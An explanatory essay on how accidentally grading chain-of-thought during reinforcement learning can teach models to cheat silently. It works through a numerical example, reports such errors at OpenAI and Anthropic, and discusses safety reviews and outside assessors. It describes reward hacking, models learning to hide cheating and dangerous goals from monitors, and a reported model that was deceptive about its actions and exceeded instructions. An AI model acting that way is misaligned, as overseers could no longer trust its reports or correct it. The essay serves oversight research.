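Suppose a model attempts a task that it can't solve honestly. At first, 50% of its attempts are honest failures. In 49% it cheats and says so in its reasoning, and in 1% it cheats without mentioning it. The grader can't detect the cheating from the answer alone. Each round of training doubles the ratio of rewarded to unrewarded attempts.

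| Type of attempt | Before training | After ten rounds, if the grader sees only the answer | After ten rounds, if the grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 50% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Cheats and admits it | 49% | 97.9% | 4.4% |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1% | 2.0% | 91.2% |

The model learns to cheat whether or not the grader sees its reasoning, because the task rewards cheating. If the grader sees only the answer, almost every cheating attempt still contains an admission, so the developers can discover the problem and repair the task. If the grader sees the reasoning, only about one attempt in 22 contains an admission.

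The difference in the program may be a single extra item in the grader's input. A reviewer can check for that item but cannot tell from the grader's code what effect it will have, because that depends on what the model already does and how long training lasts. If silent cheating made up one in a million attempts at the start, instead of one in a hundred, it would still be only 0.1% of attempts after ten rounds, but about 51% after twenty.

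Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it either. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, notes that training on answers alone can also change the reasoning. Developers also sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that hides its intentions.

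### A grading error found after release

OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought, but broke it by accident. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller "mini" models. The company found the error after building an automated system that searches training runs for this kind of error.

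According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI compared the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference. It also found that a monitor's ability to detect bad behaviour from the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and again saw no effect on the monitor's ability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

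OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had not clearly become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy and said it was working on better internal processes.

Redwood Research broadly agreed, and estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern the error had caused. It also explained that the measurements could have missed a small effect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of attempts just because their instructions differ slightly, and a comparison with that much variation could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

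The error could also have had a rarer but more important effect if the model sometimes mentioned a dangerous goal. Suppose it did so in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lost its reward each time. That would be only 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts overall, but a very large training run might contain enough of them to teach the model not to mention the goal. The general monitoring measure could stay the same, because the rest of the model's reasoning would not have changed. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed such evidence.

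OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and they did not produce the changes in reasoning that the researchers tested for. This is useful evidence about those changes, but a model's habit of occasionally mentioning a dangerous goal might disappear faster. Outsiders also cannot calculate the total pressure on the released models, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as a trade secret.

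Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error had affected Opus 4.6, and there had been a miscommunication about the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after discovering the earlier error.

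These were failures of ordinary design assurance. The requirement was clear, and engineers can check whether a piece of text reaches a grader by tracing data through conventional code. Developers could require a run to pass an automated check for this before it starts. Removing the fault after training does not undo its effect on the weights, so OpenAI also had to investigate the models' behaviour.

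### Who decides, and who can check

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is less definite than DO-178C, which specifies the checks that someone other than the author must carry out at level B.

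Such reviews can lead to a rejection. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI reportedly based its decision on tests of the finished model's behaviour, not on an inspection of its weights or training plan. The company hopes to reuse the same base model with more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed safety cases would be a great improvement if OpenAI implemented them fully, but he is unsure that they would be enough.

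In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, some access to its training evidence. Depending on the evaluation, they can examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and talk to the engineers. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

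Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will assess, "Training did not incentivize subversion", concerns the design of the training procedure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

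The claim will be hard to prove by sampling. If subversion earned a reward in 1.5 of every 100,000 training attempts, a random sample of 10,000 attempts would have only about a 14% chance of including such a case. An automated search could cover every attempt, but the assessors would first have to describe what subversion looks like in a training record. That is harder than checking whether a grader received the chain of thought.
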